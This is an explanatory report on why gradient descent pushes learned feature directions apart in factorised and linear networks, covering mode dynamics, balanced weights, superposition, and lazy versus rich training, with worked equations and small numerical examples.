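# Why gradient descent drives learned features apart in factorised models, and when features share directions instead

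## Factorised models, feature directions and what it means for features to separate

A neural network computes its output from its input through one or more hidden layers, which are lists of numbers that nobody specifies in advance. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures the error on a set of examples, calculates how the error would change with each adjustable number in the network (each weight), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Because the error depends only on the outputs, where the hidden layer stores each piece of information about the input is a by-product of training, but it matters to anyone who wants to understand how a trained network works internally. Theoretical work that began with small linear networks suggests that gradient descent tends to push the hidden representations of different properties apart. Large trained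 networks nevertheless seem to pack many properties into overlapping representations.

### Two standard models and one equation

Most of the theory concerns two kinds of model. The two-layer linear network multiplies the input x by a matrix W1, which gives the hidden vector h = W1 x, and then multiplies h by a second matrix W2:

ŷ = W2 W1 x

This network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it trains differently because the error depends on products of weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks as linear in their inputs but highly nonlinear in their parameters. In the smallest case, the model is ŷ = b a x, where a and b are single-number weights, and the right answer is 6x. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(6 − ab), so a hardly moves while b is near zero and moves quickly once b has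 grown. A factorised model is one whose output depends on products of trained weights in this way.

The other kind adds up the contributions of hidden neurons:

f(x) = Σ_k a_k σ(w_k · x)

Neuron k sums the inputs weighted by its input weights w_k, applies a fixed function σ, multiplies the result by its output weights a_k, and adds that to the output. The function σ is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If σ returns its input unchanged, the model is the linear network again, with the w_k as the rows of W1 and the a_k as the columns of W2.

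Gradient descent moves in steps, and steps are awkward to analyse. Theorists therefore let the step size shrink towards zero, so that training becomes a smooth motion, gradient flow. One equation covers all the weights θ, with L for the loss (the measure of error):

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

For the linear network with squared error, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, wrote this out layer by layer. When the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it reads

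τ dW1/dt = W2^T (C − W2 W1)

τ dW2/dt = (C − W2 W1) W1^T

where C is the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs and τ sets the time scale. The bracket is what the network has still to learn, and each layer changes at a rate equal to that remainder multiplied by the other layer: the b(6 − ab) of the small example, in matrix form. Sums of neurons behave alike in this respect. With a squared-error loss, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, neurons interact during training only through the residual, the gap between target and output. Whatever pushes features apart in these models has to act through that gap.

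### Features as directions

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that supplied much of the vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition among the field's ten open directions. A more modest definition is enough for theory of small models: a feature is a property of the input that improves the model's performance on the task when the model represents it. It may be a single input coordinate, or a direction in a "teacher", a fixed network whose outputs the model is trained to copy.

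A feature direction is the vector that the model adds to its hidden layer when the feature is present. If the features have values x_1, x_2 and so on, and directions d_1, d_2 and so on, the hidden vector is

h = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + …

When the features are the input coordinates of a linear network, d_i is the i-th column of W1, while a neuron is a row of W1. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up the two.

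The overlap of two directions is their dot product, d_i · d_j, which is zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal). Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, a measure that ignores length and runs from −1 to 1. Overlap matters when something downstream tries to read a feature back. The simplest readout takes the dot product of h with the feature's own direction:

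d_i · h = |d_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) x_j

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls the two parts signal and cross-talk. The error that cross-talk causes is called interference. A few examples in a two-dimensional hidden layer, with directions of length one, illustrate this.

| Directions | Feature values | Hidden vector | Readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
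| Two, on the axes: (1, 0), (0, 1) | 3, 5 | (3, 5) | 3, 5 |
| The same two, turned by 45°: (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | 3, 5 | (−1.41, 5.66) | 3, 5 |
| Three, at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 4, −2, −2 |
| The same three | 4, 2, 0 | (3, 1.73) | 3, 0, −3 |
| The same three | 4, 4, 4 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A two-dimensional hidden space can hold two features at right angles without interference, however the pair is rotated, but a third feature makes some interference unavoidable. If three unit-length feature directions are 120° apart, every pair has an overlap of −1/2, so a single active feature of value 4 produces a readout of −2 for each of the others. A ReLU sets those negative readouts to zero, which makes recovery exact as long as only one feature is active and values are never negative. If a second feature is also active, with value 2, the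 ReLU output is 3, 0, 0 and the second feature is lost. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no readout could distinguish this input from an empty one.

Features with overlapping directions can sometimes still be read without interference. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but reading the first feature along (1, −0.75) instead of along its own direction gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. A linear readout can remove any overlap this way as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others, which is never true of three directions in a plane.

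The total overlap also has a lower bound. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs of different directions are at least n(n − m)/m. The matrix of all dot products has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so the squared entries of the matrix sum to at least n²/m, and the diagonal contributes n of that sum. For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5, and the 120° arrangement meets it, with six ordered pairs contributing 1/4 each.

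This floor is less restrictive in high dimensions than it looks, because the overlap can be spread thinly over many pairs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that the number of directions that can have all their pairwise overlaps below any fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition means representing more features than there are hidden dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, any layer that compresses a long input into a short vector would count as superposition. Most accounts also assume that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together and so rarely interfere.

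A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and such neurons are common. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites a count of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, in which short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. The second figure is weaker evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron that resists a short description may have no describable pattern at all.

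If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the second row of the table, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are orthogonal and the features don't interfere. The forum post gives a less artificial example, a network of four ReLU neurons that learns to multiply two numbers x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a natural solution bases its neurons on x + y and x − y. Each neuron then responds to both inputs, even though four neurons are more than enough to represent two dimensions separately. Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons in real networks are polysemantic, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the effect it accounts for compared with these alternatives.

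### Three claims about separation

The statement that gradient descent separates features can mean at least three things.

Separation can mean orthogonality, where the directions of different features end up at right angles in hidden space. Saxe and colleagues derived a result of this kind for modes, the independent input-output patterns given by a singular value decomposition of the matrix C, each with a strength s. Their equations contain a repulsive term between every pair of modes.

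Separation can mean specialisation, where each neuron comes to represent one feature, or staggered learning, where the network learns features at different times. In the linear network, the time needed to learn a mode of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a mode of strength 4 takes about a quarter of the time that a mode of strength 1 does.

Specialisation implies orthogonality. If no neuron is used for two features, every term in the dot product of two feature directions has a zero factor, so the dot product is zero. Few other implications of this kind hold. Orthogonality does not require staggered learning, because two modes of equal strength can grow at the same pace along orthogonal directions. A staircase in the loss curve does not determine the angles between feature directions either, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs.

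### Why orthogonal directions need not line up with neurons

In a linear network, orthogonal feature directions do not imply that individual neurons specialise in particular features. Let R be any rotation of hidden space, and replace W1 with R W1 and W2 with W2 R^T. The output is then W2 R^T R W1 x, which equals the original W2 W1 x because R^T R is the identity. The rotation also preserves lengths and angles in hidden space, so orthogonal directions stay orthogonal, but it changes how much each neuron responds to each feature.

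Training does not break the tie. Put the rotated matrices into the gradient flow equations and the bracket stays the same, while the rate of change of W1 picks up a factor R on the left. A network that starts from rotated weights therefore follows the rotated path for ever. The usual random starting weights, independent draws from a bell curve, favour no rotation over any other, and so neither does the trained result. The neurons of a linear network are coordinate axes that somebody happened to choose. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, do not respect this symmetry.)

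The freedom is wider than rotation, so the output doesn't determine whether feature directions are orthogonal either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) notes that any invertible matrix Q can replace R if its inverse is applied to W2. Such a matrix can stretch and shear, so it can tilt two orthogonal directions until they nearly coincide without changing the output. The paper illustrates this with a solution to a small classification task in which the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

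So the task alone does not fix the angles. Something else has to, and the size of the weights is one candidate. Among all the solutions of a linear network, Braun and colleagues show, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the form

W1 = R √S V^T and W2 = U √S R^T

where the columns of V and U hold the input and output patterns of the modes, S holds their strengths, and R now has orthonormal columns but is otherwise arbitrary. Each mode then has a hidden direction of length √s, orthogonal to all the others. This is the matrix version of solving ab = 6 with the smallest a² + b², which forces a = b = √6. Only the rotation remains free. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights ties hidden representations to the task, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

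The same freedom allows the angles between hidden vectors to change without affecting the model's output. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted invertible maps into a small trained digit classifier and their inverses into the next layer. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Because Cain imposed these maps by hand, the experiment shows which changes leave the output intact but gives little evidence about which angles training produces. A cosine is therefore informative only alongside an explanation of why training should prefer one set of angles.

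Applying a nonlinearity to each neuron makes the choice of axes matter. Rotating the hidden vector (3, 5) by 45° gives (−1.41, 5.66), and applying a ReLU and rotating back gives (4, 4). Without the rotation, the ReLU would leave (3, 5) unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Some changes to the hidden layer still preserve the network's output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied a broad class of these changes in sums of nonlinear neurons and found that they act on the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or scaling the responses of neurons. For instance, a ReLU neuron can double its input weights and halve its output weights, or split into two copies that divide its output weights between them. None of these operations blends two existing neurons the way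 a rotation does. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether neurons in such networks specialise, though a privileged basis does not guarantee that they do.

### Room, and the puzzle

Features can all be orthogonal to one another only if there are at least as many dimensions as features, because a space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions. In much of machine learning, "overparameterised" means having more parameters than data points. In the theory of feature directions, it means having at least as many hidden dimensions or neurons as features to represent, and this report uses that second meaning from here on. A network can meet one definition without meeting the other. A network with 1,000 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and one output has 5,005 weights, so if it is trained on 2,000 examples to copy a teacher with 20 neurons, it is overparameterised only in the first sense.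 A network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output has 220 weights, so if it learns 10 features from a million examples, it is overparameterised only in the second sense.

Large language models appear to be well past that limit. According to *Math for AI safety*, their layers have thousands of dimensions, but they seem to represent millions of distinct concepts. Linear networks behave as one might expect if gradient descent pushes features apart. They give the most useful features a dimension each and leave out the rest because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. But Elhage and colleagues also found that small models with a ReLU at the output readily superpose features when trained on sparse ones. A shortage of dimensions is not the whole explanation either, since Shi and colleagues review models in which neurons end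 up sharing features even though every feature could have had its own dimension.

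## Repulsion between features in linear networks (1989 to 2013)

Theorists described the loss surface of the two-layer linear network well before anyone solved for the path that training takes across it. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved that every local minimum of the network's squared error is a global minimum. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where the error still falls in some direction. In the small network ŷ = b a x with the target 6x, the point a = b = 0 is a saddle point. A step to a = b = 0.1 lowers the error, while a step to a = 0.1 and b = −0.1 raises it.

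Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the theorem to linear networks of any depth and width. With more than one hidden layer, some saddle points are so flat that the curvature of the loss can't be used to find a way down. Saddle points can slow training even with a single hidden layer. Baldi observed in a companion paper that those with lower error are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them.

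If the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one and the hidden layer has enough dimensions, the global minima are the weights for which W2 W1 equals C, the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Training then has no stable endpoint at which one mode still interferes with the output of another. However, this result constrains only the outputs and does not determine the directions in the hidden layer.

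### Rewriting the weights as modes

Saxe and colleagues worked out how the hidden directions move. If the inputs have correlation matrix Σ, the gradient flow equation for W1 acquires an extra factor:

τ dW1/dt = W2^T (C − W2 W1 Σ)

The equation for W2 changes in the same way. They first assumed whitened inputs, so Σ is the identity matrix and drops out. Preprocessing can always whiten the inputs if Σ is invertible, and C then contains all the information about the task.

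The second step is the singular value decomposition, which splits C into modes:

C = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

Each mode links an input pattern v_i to an output pattern u_i with strength s_i. The input patterns are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output patterns. An example simplified from one in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, has two items, a canary and a salmon, and three properties. Both animals can move, only the canary can fly, and only the salmon can swim. With one input for each item, C has the rows (1, 1) for moving, (1, 0) for flying and (0, 1) for swimming. The stronger mode, of strength √3, links the input pattern (0.71, 0.71) to the output pattern (0.82, 0.41, 0.41), which is roughly what the two animals have in common. The weaker mode, of strength 1, links (0.71, −0.71) to (0, 0.71,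 −0.71), which is how they differ.

The third step is a change of variables. Instead of following single weights, follow two vectors for each mode:

a_i = W1 v_i and b_i = W2^T u_i

Both are vectors in the hidden space. The vector a_i is the mode's feature direction, which is the hidden vector produced by the input v_i. The vector b_i is the mode's readout, and its dot product with the hidden vector is the amount of u_i in the output.

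To find how a_i moves, apply the equation for W1 to v_i. The remainder C − W2 W1 turns v_i into a combination of output patterns. The coefficient of u_i is s_i − a_i · b_i, and the coefficient of every other u_j is −a_i · b_j, because C contributes nothing there. Multiplying by W2^T then replaces each u_j with b_j. The result, with the equation for b_i that follows in the same way, is

τ da_i/dt = (s_i − a_i · b_i) b_i − Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · b_j) b_j

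τ db_i/dt = (s_i − a_i · b_i) a_i − Σ_{j≠i} (b_i · a_j) a_j

These equations are gradient flow on the energy

E = ½ Σ_i (s_i − a_i · b_i)² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} (a_i · b_j)²

which is the original squared error in new coordinates, apart from a constant that no linear network could remove.

### Growth and repulsion

Until a mode is fully learned, the growth term (s_i − a_i · b_i) b_i moves a_i along b_i, and the matching term in the other equation moves b_i along a_i. The two vectors lengthen and turn towards each other until their dot product reaches s_i. Saxe and colleagues describe this as cooperation between the layers.

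The repulsion term −(a_i · b_j) b_j reduces the component of a_i along b_j, the readout of another mode. Acting alone, it changes the overlap a_i · b_j at the rate −(a_i · b_j) |b_j|² / τ, so the overlap shrinks towards zero and never crosses it. The name "repulsion" is slightly misleading, because the term pushes the two vectors apart only when the angle between them is acute. It vanishes at a right angle and pulls them back together if the angle is obtuse.

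When the input contains only pattern i, the network should produce none of output pattern j. The amount it does produce, a_i · b_j, is interference, and the squared error penalises it. Repulsion in a linear network is the gradient of this squared interference term in the energy, so it needs no separate assumption beyond the loss having such a term.

The equations are this simple because the inputs are whitened. Saxe and colleagues show in an appendix that the modes can still evolve independently when the inputs have unequal variances, if the main axes of variation in the input coincide with the patterns v_i.

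### Two features in numbers

The force is easiest to see when a single matrix does both jobs. Suppose that a network encodes its input as Wx and decodes it with the transpose, x̂ = W^T W x, and that the task is to reproduce the input. Each input coordinate is then a mode of strength 1, and its direction and readout are the same vector w_i, a column of W. Take the loss

L = ¼ ||I − W^T W||²

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. With τ set to 1, gradient flow gives

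dw_i/dt = (1 − |w_i|²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) w_j

If two vectors have length one and an overlap of 0.6, their growth terms are zero because both already have the right length. Each vector moves at −0.6 times the other. Each movement lowers the overlap at a rate of 0.6, so together they lower it at a rate of 1.2.

Part of that fall in the dot product occurs because each vector shortens, at a rate of 0.36. The cosine of the angle between the vectors therefore falls more slowly than the dot product, at a rate of 0.77. Once the vectors' lengths drop below one, the growth terms lengthen them again.

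| Time | Squared length of each vector | Overlap | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For two features and any lengths, a little algebra gives the rate at which the angle φ between them opens:

d(cos φ)/dt = −(|w_1|² + |w_2|²) sin²φ cos φ

The turning rate is multiplied by the sum of squared lengths, so short vectors barely turn. At a length of 0.01, the same pair would turn 10,000 times more slowly, but its growth terms would lengthen the vectors at almost full speed. Features that start small therefore grow first and separate only once they are long enough to interfere noticeably.

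The rate is also zero when the vectors are parallel. Two identical vectors have identical gradients, so they stay identical and settle at a length of 0.71, where growth and repulsion cancel. The loss there is ¼ instead of zero. This is one of Baldi and Hornik's saddle points. If the two vectors differ even slightly, the gap between them initially grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, and it keeps growing until they are orthogonal.

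### The growth curve of a mode

With two separate weight matrices, the repulsion terms couple every mode to every other, and Saxe and colleagues could not solve the equations for arbitrary starting weights. They solved a special case in which a_i and b_i both lie along a direction r_i and the directions of different modes are orthogonal. All the repulsion terms are then zero, and they remain zero throughout training. Each mode reduces to two numbers, the lengths a and b of its vectors:

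τ da/dt = b (s − ab) and τ db/dt = a (s − ab)

The squares a² and b² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. If the lengths start out equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength u = ab obeys

τ du/dt = 2u (s − u)

To solve this, collect everything containing u on one side and use the identity 1/(u(s − u)) = (1/s)(1/u + 1/(s − u)). Integration gives ln(u/(s − u)) = 2st/τ + constant. With u_0 as the starting value, the solution is

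u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u_0 − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

This is the sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve of logistic growth. At first u grows exponentially, but from such a tiny value that it stays near zero for a long time. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. Going from a small value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so the time is inversely proportional to the strength s, apart from the slowly varying logarithm.

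For example, if u_0 is 0.001 and τ is 1, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at time 3.45. The times differ by a factor of 3.3 rather than 4 because of the logarithm. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1 per cent of its final strength. Saxe and colleagues found the same dependence on 1/s when a and b start out slightly unequal.

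None of this happens without the factorisation. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues compared the two-layer network with a single trained matrix, where a mode that starts at zero follows

u(t) = s (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Every mode then reaches half its strength at time 0.69, whatever s is, and there is no plateau at the start.

### What the simulations tested

The exact solution assumes that the modes are orthogonal from the start, so it cannot show that training makes them orthogonal. Whether it describes a network with random starting weights has to be tested by experiment. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on 32 orthogonal input patterns. Each pattern had 1,000 output properties, generated by a random process on a branching tree so that patterns on neighbouring branches tended to share properties. For seven of the modes, they compared the formula's curves with those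 of a linear network with small random starting weights and those of a network with the S-shaped function tanh in its hidden layer.

The formula gave what they called a reasonable approximation in both cases. They also measured how far the time of half learning lagged behind the formula in 100 simulations, and attributed the lag to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, to the nonlinearity. They cautioned that the agreement with the tanh network was probably specific to the problem. They measured the strength of each mode from the correlation between the network's inputs and outputs, so the experiment supports the growth curve but gives no direct evidence about the angles between hidden directions.

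More recently, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) tracked the interference between modes during training in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They trained linear networks with layers of 12 neurons on a task with three modes, of strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, using one random example per step. They measured the products a_i · b_j for different modes, which they call cross modes. Most stayed small throughout, but a few rose to a peak while the network was learning a mode and then fell again. The largest peak involved the two strongest modes, and Corlouer and colleagues suggest this may be because the second is already growing visibly while the network is still learning the first. The assumption of independent modes is thus a good approximation for most of training but can fail briefly while the network is learning a mode.

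The growth curve has also been useful outside linear networks. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a nonlinear network with 1,000 hidden neurons on five tasks that occurred with different frequencies. In each task, the network had to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. After they fitted one constant on a network trained on a single task, the sigmoid formula predicted when the larger network would learn each of the five. But every input belonged to only one task, and their model assumes that the tasks are independent, so its success provides little evidence about repulsion.

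### A solution with overlapping features

Saxe and colleagues concluded that repulsion pushes the vectors of different modes apart until they are orthogonal. The equations alone do not guarantee this for the feature directions, because the energy does not contain a_1 · a_2, the overlap between them. The force on a_1 from the second mode depends on a_1 · b_2, the overlap between the first mode's feature direction and the second mode's readout.

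Take two modes of strength 1 and a two-dimensional hidden layer with

a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (1, 1)

b_1 = (1, −1), b_2 = (0, 1)

Then a_1 · b_1 = 1 and a_2 · b_2 = 1, so the network has learned both modes completely, and a_1 · b_2 = 0 and a_2 · b_1 = 0, so there is no interference. The loss is zero and every term in the equations of motion is zero, so the weights will never change. Yet the two feature directions are 45° apart, with an overlap of 1. The readouts compensate for this overlap by being 135° apart.

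Any two directions in the plane that do not lie on the same line can fit the task exactly, given the right pair of readouts. Baldi and Hornik had already noted this freedom to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers without changing the network's output. They expected the matrix reached by gradient descent to look rather random, which they used to explain why the work in trained networks seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden neurons. But a pure rotation would spread the work just as well, so an even spread doesn't show whether the feature directions overlap.

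### Why balanced weights make the directions orthogonal

Saxe and colleagues knew of this freedom. In a passage on pretraining, they wrote the solution with an arbitrary invertible matrix and argued that small random starting weights bring that matrix close to a rotation, since both layers then contribute about equally. The precise form of "contribute equally" is the balance condition

W1 W1^T = W2^T W2

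In the new variables, it requires the sum of a_i a_i^T over all modes to equal the sum of b_i b_i^T. The example above violates it because the first sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), while the second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

Suppose that the weights are balanced and that the loss has reached its minimum, so that W2 W1 = C. Then

C^T C = W1^T (W2^T W2) W1 = W1^T (W1 W1^T) W1 = (W1^T W1)²

So W1^T W1 is a square root of C^T C. It is also symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and C^T C has only one square root of that kind. The singular value decomposition supplies it:

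W1^T W1 = s_1 v_1 v_1^T + s_2 v_2 v_2^T + …

The overlap of two feature directions is a_i · a_j = v_i^T W1^T W1 v_j. Since the input patterns are orthogonal, this is zero for two different modes and s_i when i = j. By the same argument applied to C C^T, the readouts are also orthogonal and have the same lengths. The squared lengths of a_i and b_i are both s_i, and so is their dot product, which is possible only if a_i = b_i.

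Once each mode's readout coincides with its direction, removing the interference between a_i and b_j also removes the overlap between a_i and a_j. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove a corresponding result for any number of layers.

When all the strengths differ, the data determine each input pattern v_i except for its sign, so it is clear which features end up orthogonal. When two strengths are equal, the proof still holds, but the choice of modes is no longer unique. For example, if a network is trained to reproduce two inputs, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are modes of strength 1, but so are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Balanced weights give the two patterns in either pair orthogonal directions, so either pair can be called the features. The rotation of the whole hidden space is also free, as it is when the strengths differ.

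The result also applies only to modes. In the two-animal example, the hidden directions for "what they share" and "how they differ" are orthogonal, but those for "canary" and "salmon" are not. Each item has a squared length of 1.37, and their overlap is 0.37, so the cosine is 0.27. The items overlap because the two modes differ in strength, and they would be orthogonal if the strengths were equal. Someone who took the input coordinates as the features could therefore find overlapping directions even in a perfectly balanced linear network.

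Under gradient flow, W1 W1^T and W2^T W2 change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A network that starts balanced therefore stays balanced, and one that starts with the weights of the counterexample can never become balanced. Corlouer and colleagues found much the same with their random training steps. From ordinary random starting weights, the imbalance shrank relative to the size of the weights, mainly because the weights grew, but it never became as small as in networks that started balanced. Small starting weights help because the imbalance they leave is small compared with the final weights.

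Balance is sufficient for orthogonality but not necessary. In the special case that Saxe and colleagues solved, a mode can have a long direction and a short readout, which violates balance, but the modes remain orthogonal because they started that way. Balanced solutions are also the ones with the smallest sum of squared weights, which Braun and colleagues identified. For two modes of strength 1, that sum is 4, compared with 6 for the overlapping solution above.

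### Too few hidden dimensions

The argument so far relies on having at least one dimension per mode. With fewer dimensions, the network cannot learn every mode without interference, so it cannot reach zero loss.

Baldi and Hornik listed the points where the gradient is zero in this case. Some leave hidden dimensions unused, and these are also saddle points. At each of the others, the network has learned m of the modes completely and ignores the rest. The remaining error is the sum of the squared strengths of the ignored modes. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and two hidden dimensions, the possibilities are as follows.

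| Modes learned | Mode ignored | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 9 |

Only the choice of the strongest modes is stable. For example, a network might learn the modes of strength 3 and 1 but ignore the mode of strength 2. Replacing u_3, the output pattern of the weakest mode, with (u_3 + ε u_2)/√(1 + ε²) tilts it slightly towards the ignored mode's pattern. With the first layer adjusted to match, this changes the error by −ε² (2² − 1²)/(1 + ε²), which is a drop for any nonzero ε and about 0.03 for ε = 0.1. The same tilt reduces the error whenever the network ignores a mode that is stronger than one it has learned. Training can linger at such a point, but even a tiny disturbance in the right direction moves it towards the stronger mode.

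A linear network with a narrow hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input, finds the space spanned by the directions in which the data vary most. This amounts to principal component analysis, the standard statistical method that keeps those directions.

Equal strengths are the borderline case. Suppose the network with the single matrix W has three features of strength 1 and two hidden dimensions. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third leaves a loss of ¼. Placing all three at 120° to each other, each with length 0.82 instead of 1, gives the same loss, because the reduction from representing the third feature equals the increase from interference. If one feature is even slightly stronger than the others, every best solution gives it a dimension of its own.

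## Why the size of the initial weights matters (from 2018)

Balanced weights make the directions of different modes orthogonal, but random starting weights are never exactly balanced. The effect of this imbalance depends on how large the starting weights are. In 2018, theorists showed that training can leave the hidden directions almost unchanged when the starting weights are large.

### One model, two starts

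Take the model f = ab with the target 6, where training adjusts both a and b. To give every start the same initial error, subtract the initial product a_0 b_0, so that f = ab − a_0 b_0 begins at exactly zero. Gradient flow on the squared error is then

da/dt = b (6 − f) and db/dt = a (6 − f)

Weights that start equal stay equal, and they stop moving once ab has grown by 6.

| | Start at 0.01 | Start at 10 |
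|---|---|---|
| Final value of a and b | 2.45 | 10.30 |
| Relative change in each weight | 245-fold | 3 per cent |
| a² + b², start to end | 0.0002 to 12 | 200 to 212 |

The last row determines the shape of the learning curve, because the output changes at the rate df/dt = (a² + b²)(6 − f). When the weights start at 10, a² + b² is almost constant and the error decays exponentially. The model then behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights, which predicts that each weight will move by 0.30, close to the actual 0.296. When the weights start at 0.01, the same approximation predicts that each will move by 300, but each moves by only 2.44.

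Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training lazy if the model follows the path of its linear approximation until training stops. The opposite is usually called rich training or feature learning. For the squared error, they showed that training is lazy if

κ = |f_0 − y| · |D²f| / |Df|²

is much smaller than one. Here f_0 is the initial output, y the target, Df the vector of first derivatives with respect to the weights and D²f the matrix of second derivatives. In the small model, κ is 6/(a² + b²), which is 0.03 for the start at 10 and 30,000 for the start at 0.01.

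Subtracting the initial output is essential here. Without it, a = b = 10 gives an output of 100, and both weights have to shrink to 2.45 to reach the target.

Width can have the same effect as scale. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) studied the neural tangent kernel, which is the general version of the factor a² + b². For two inputs x and x', the kernel multiplies the derivatives of the output at x and at x' with respect to each weight and sums the products. It determines how much a training step on x' changes the output at x. They proved that in an infinitely wide network with the usual random initialisation, the kernel has a fixed value that training does not change.

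A sum of m products shows why:

f = (a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + … + a_m b_m)/√m

Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1, with signs that make the output zero. To bring the output to 6, each weight has to move by only 3/√m, which is 0.03 for a width of m = 10,000. As the width grows, each hidden neuron changes less, but the combined effect of these changes on the output doesn't shrink.

Lazy training is easier to analyse, but Chizat and colleagues found that it performs worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a wide version of the image classifier ResNet got 91.0 per cent of test images right after normal training and 56.7 per cent after lazy training. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks to copy a teacher with three neurons. The neurons turned towards the teacher's directions when the starting weights were small, but when the starting weights were large, the network fitted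 the training examples without finding those directions.

### What gradient flow conserves

The imbalance between the layers controls how far the hidden directions can end up from orthogonal. For any loss that depends on the weights only through the product W2 W1, let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that product. With squared error and whitened inputs, G is the familiar remainder C − W2 W1. Gradient flow is

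τ dW1/dt = W2^T G and τ dW2/dt = G W1^T

and the product rule gives

τ d(W1 W1^T)/dt = W2^T G W1^T + W1 G^T W2

τ d(W2^T W2)/dt = W1 G^T W2 + W2^T G W1^T

The right-hand sides are the same, so the imbalance D = W1 W1^T − W2^T W2 never changes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, note that this holds for any loss and any two neighbouring layers of a deeper linear network. In the model f = ab, if a starts at 3 and b at 0, a² − b² stays at 9, so the weights reach the target at a = 3.46 and b = 1.73 rather than at a = b = 2.45.

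Conservation also links imbalance to laziness. Suppose that a network is balanced and its output is zero, so W2 W1 = 0. Then

(W2 W2^T)² = W2 (W2^T W2) W2^T = W2 W1 W1^T W2^T = 0

so W2 is zero, and by balance W1 is zero too. A linear network that combines large starting weights with zero output must therefore be unbalanced, unless the modeller subtracts the initial output by hand.

For two modes of equal strength s in a two-dimensional hidden layer, it is possible to work out how much overlap a given imbalance allows. Let D have the eigenvalues d and −d. Once the network has learned both modes, W1 W1^T has the eigenvalues √(s² + d²/4) + d/2 and √(s² + d²/4) − d/2. The cosine between two feature directions can be at most the difference of these eigenvalues divided by their sum:

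largest cosine = (d/2) / √(s² + d²/4)

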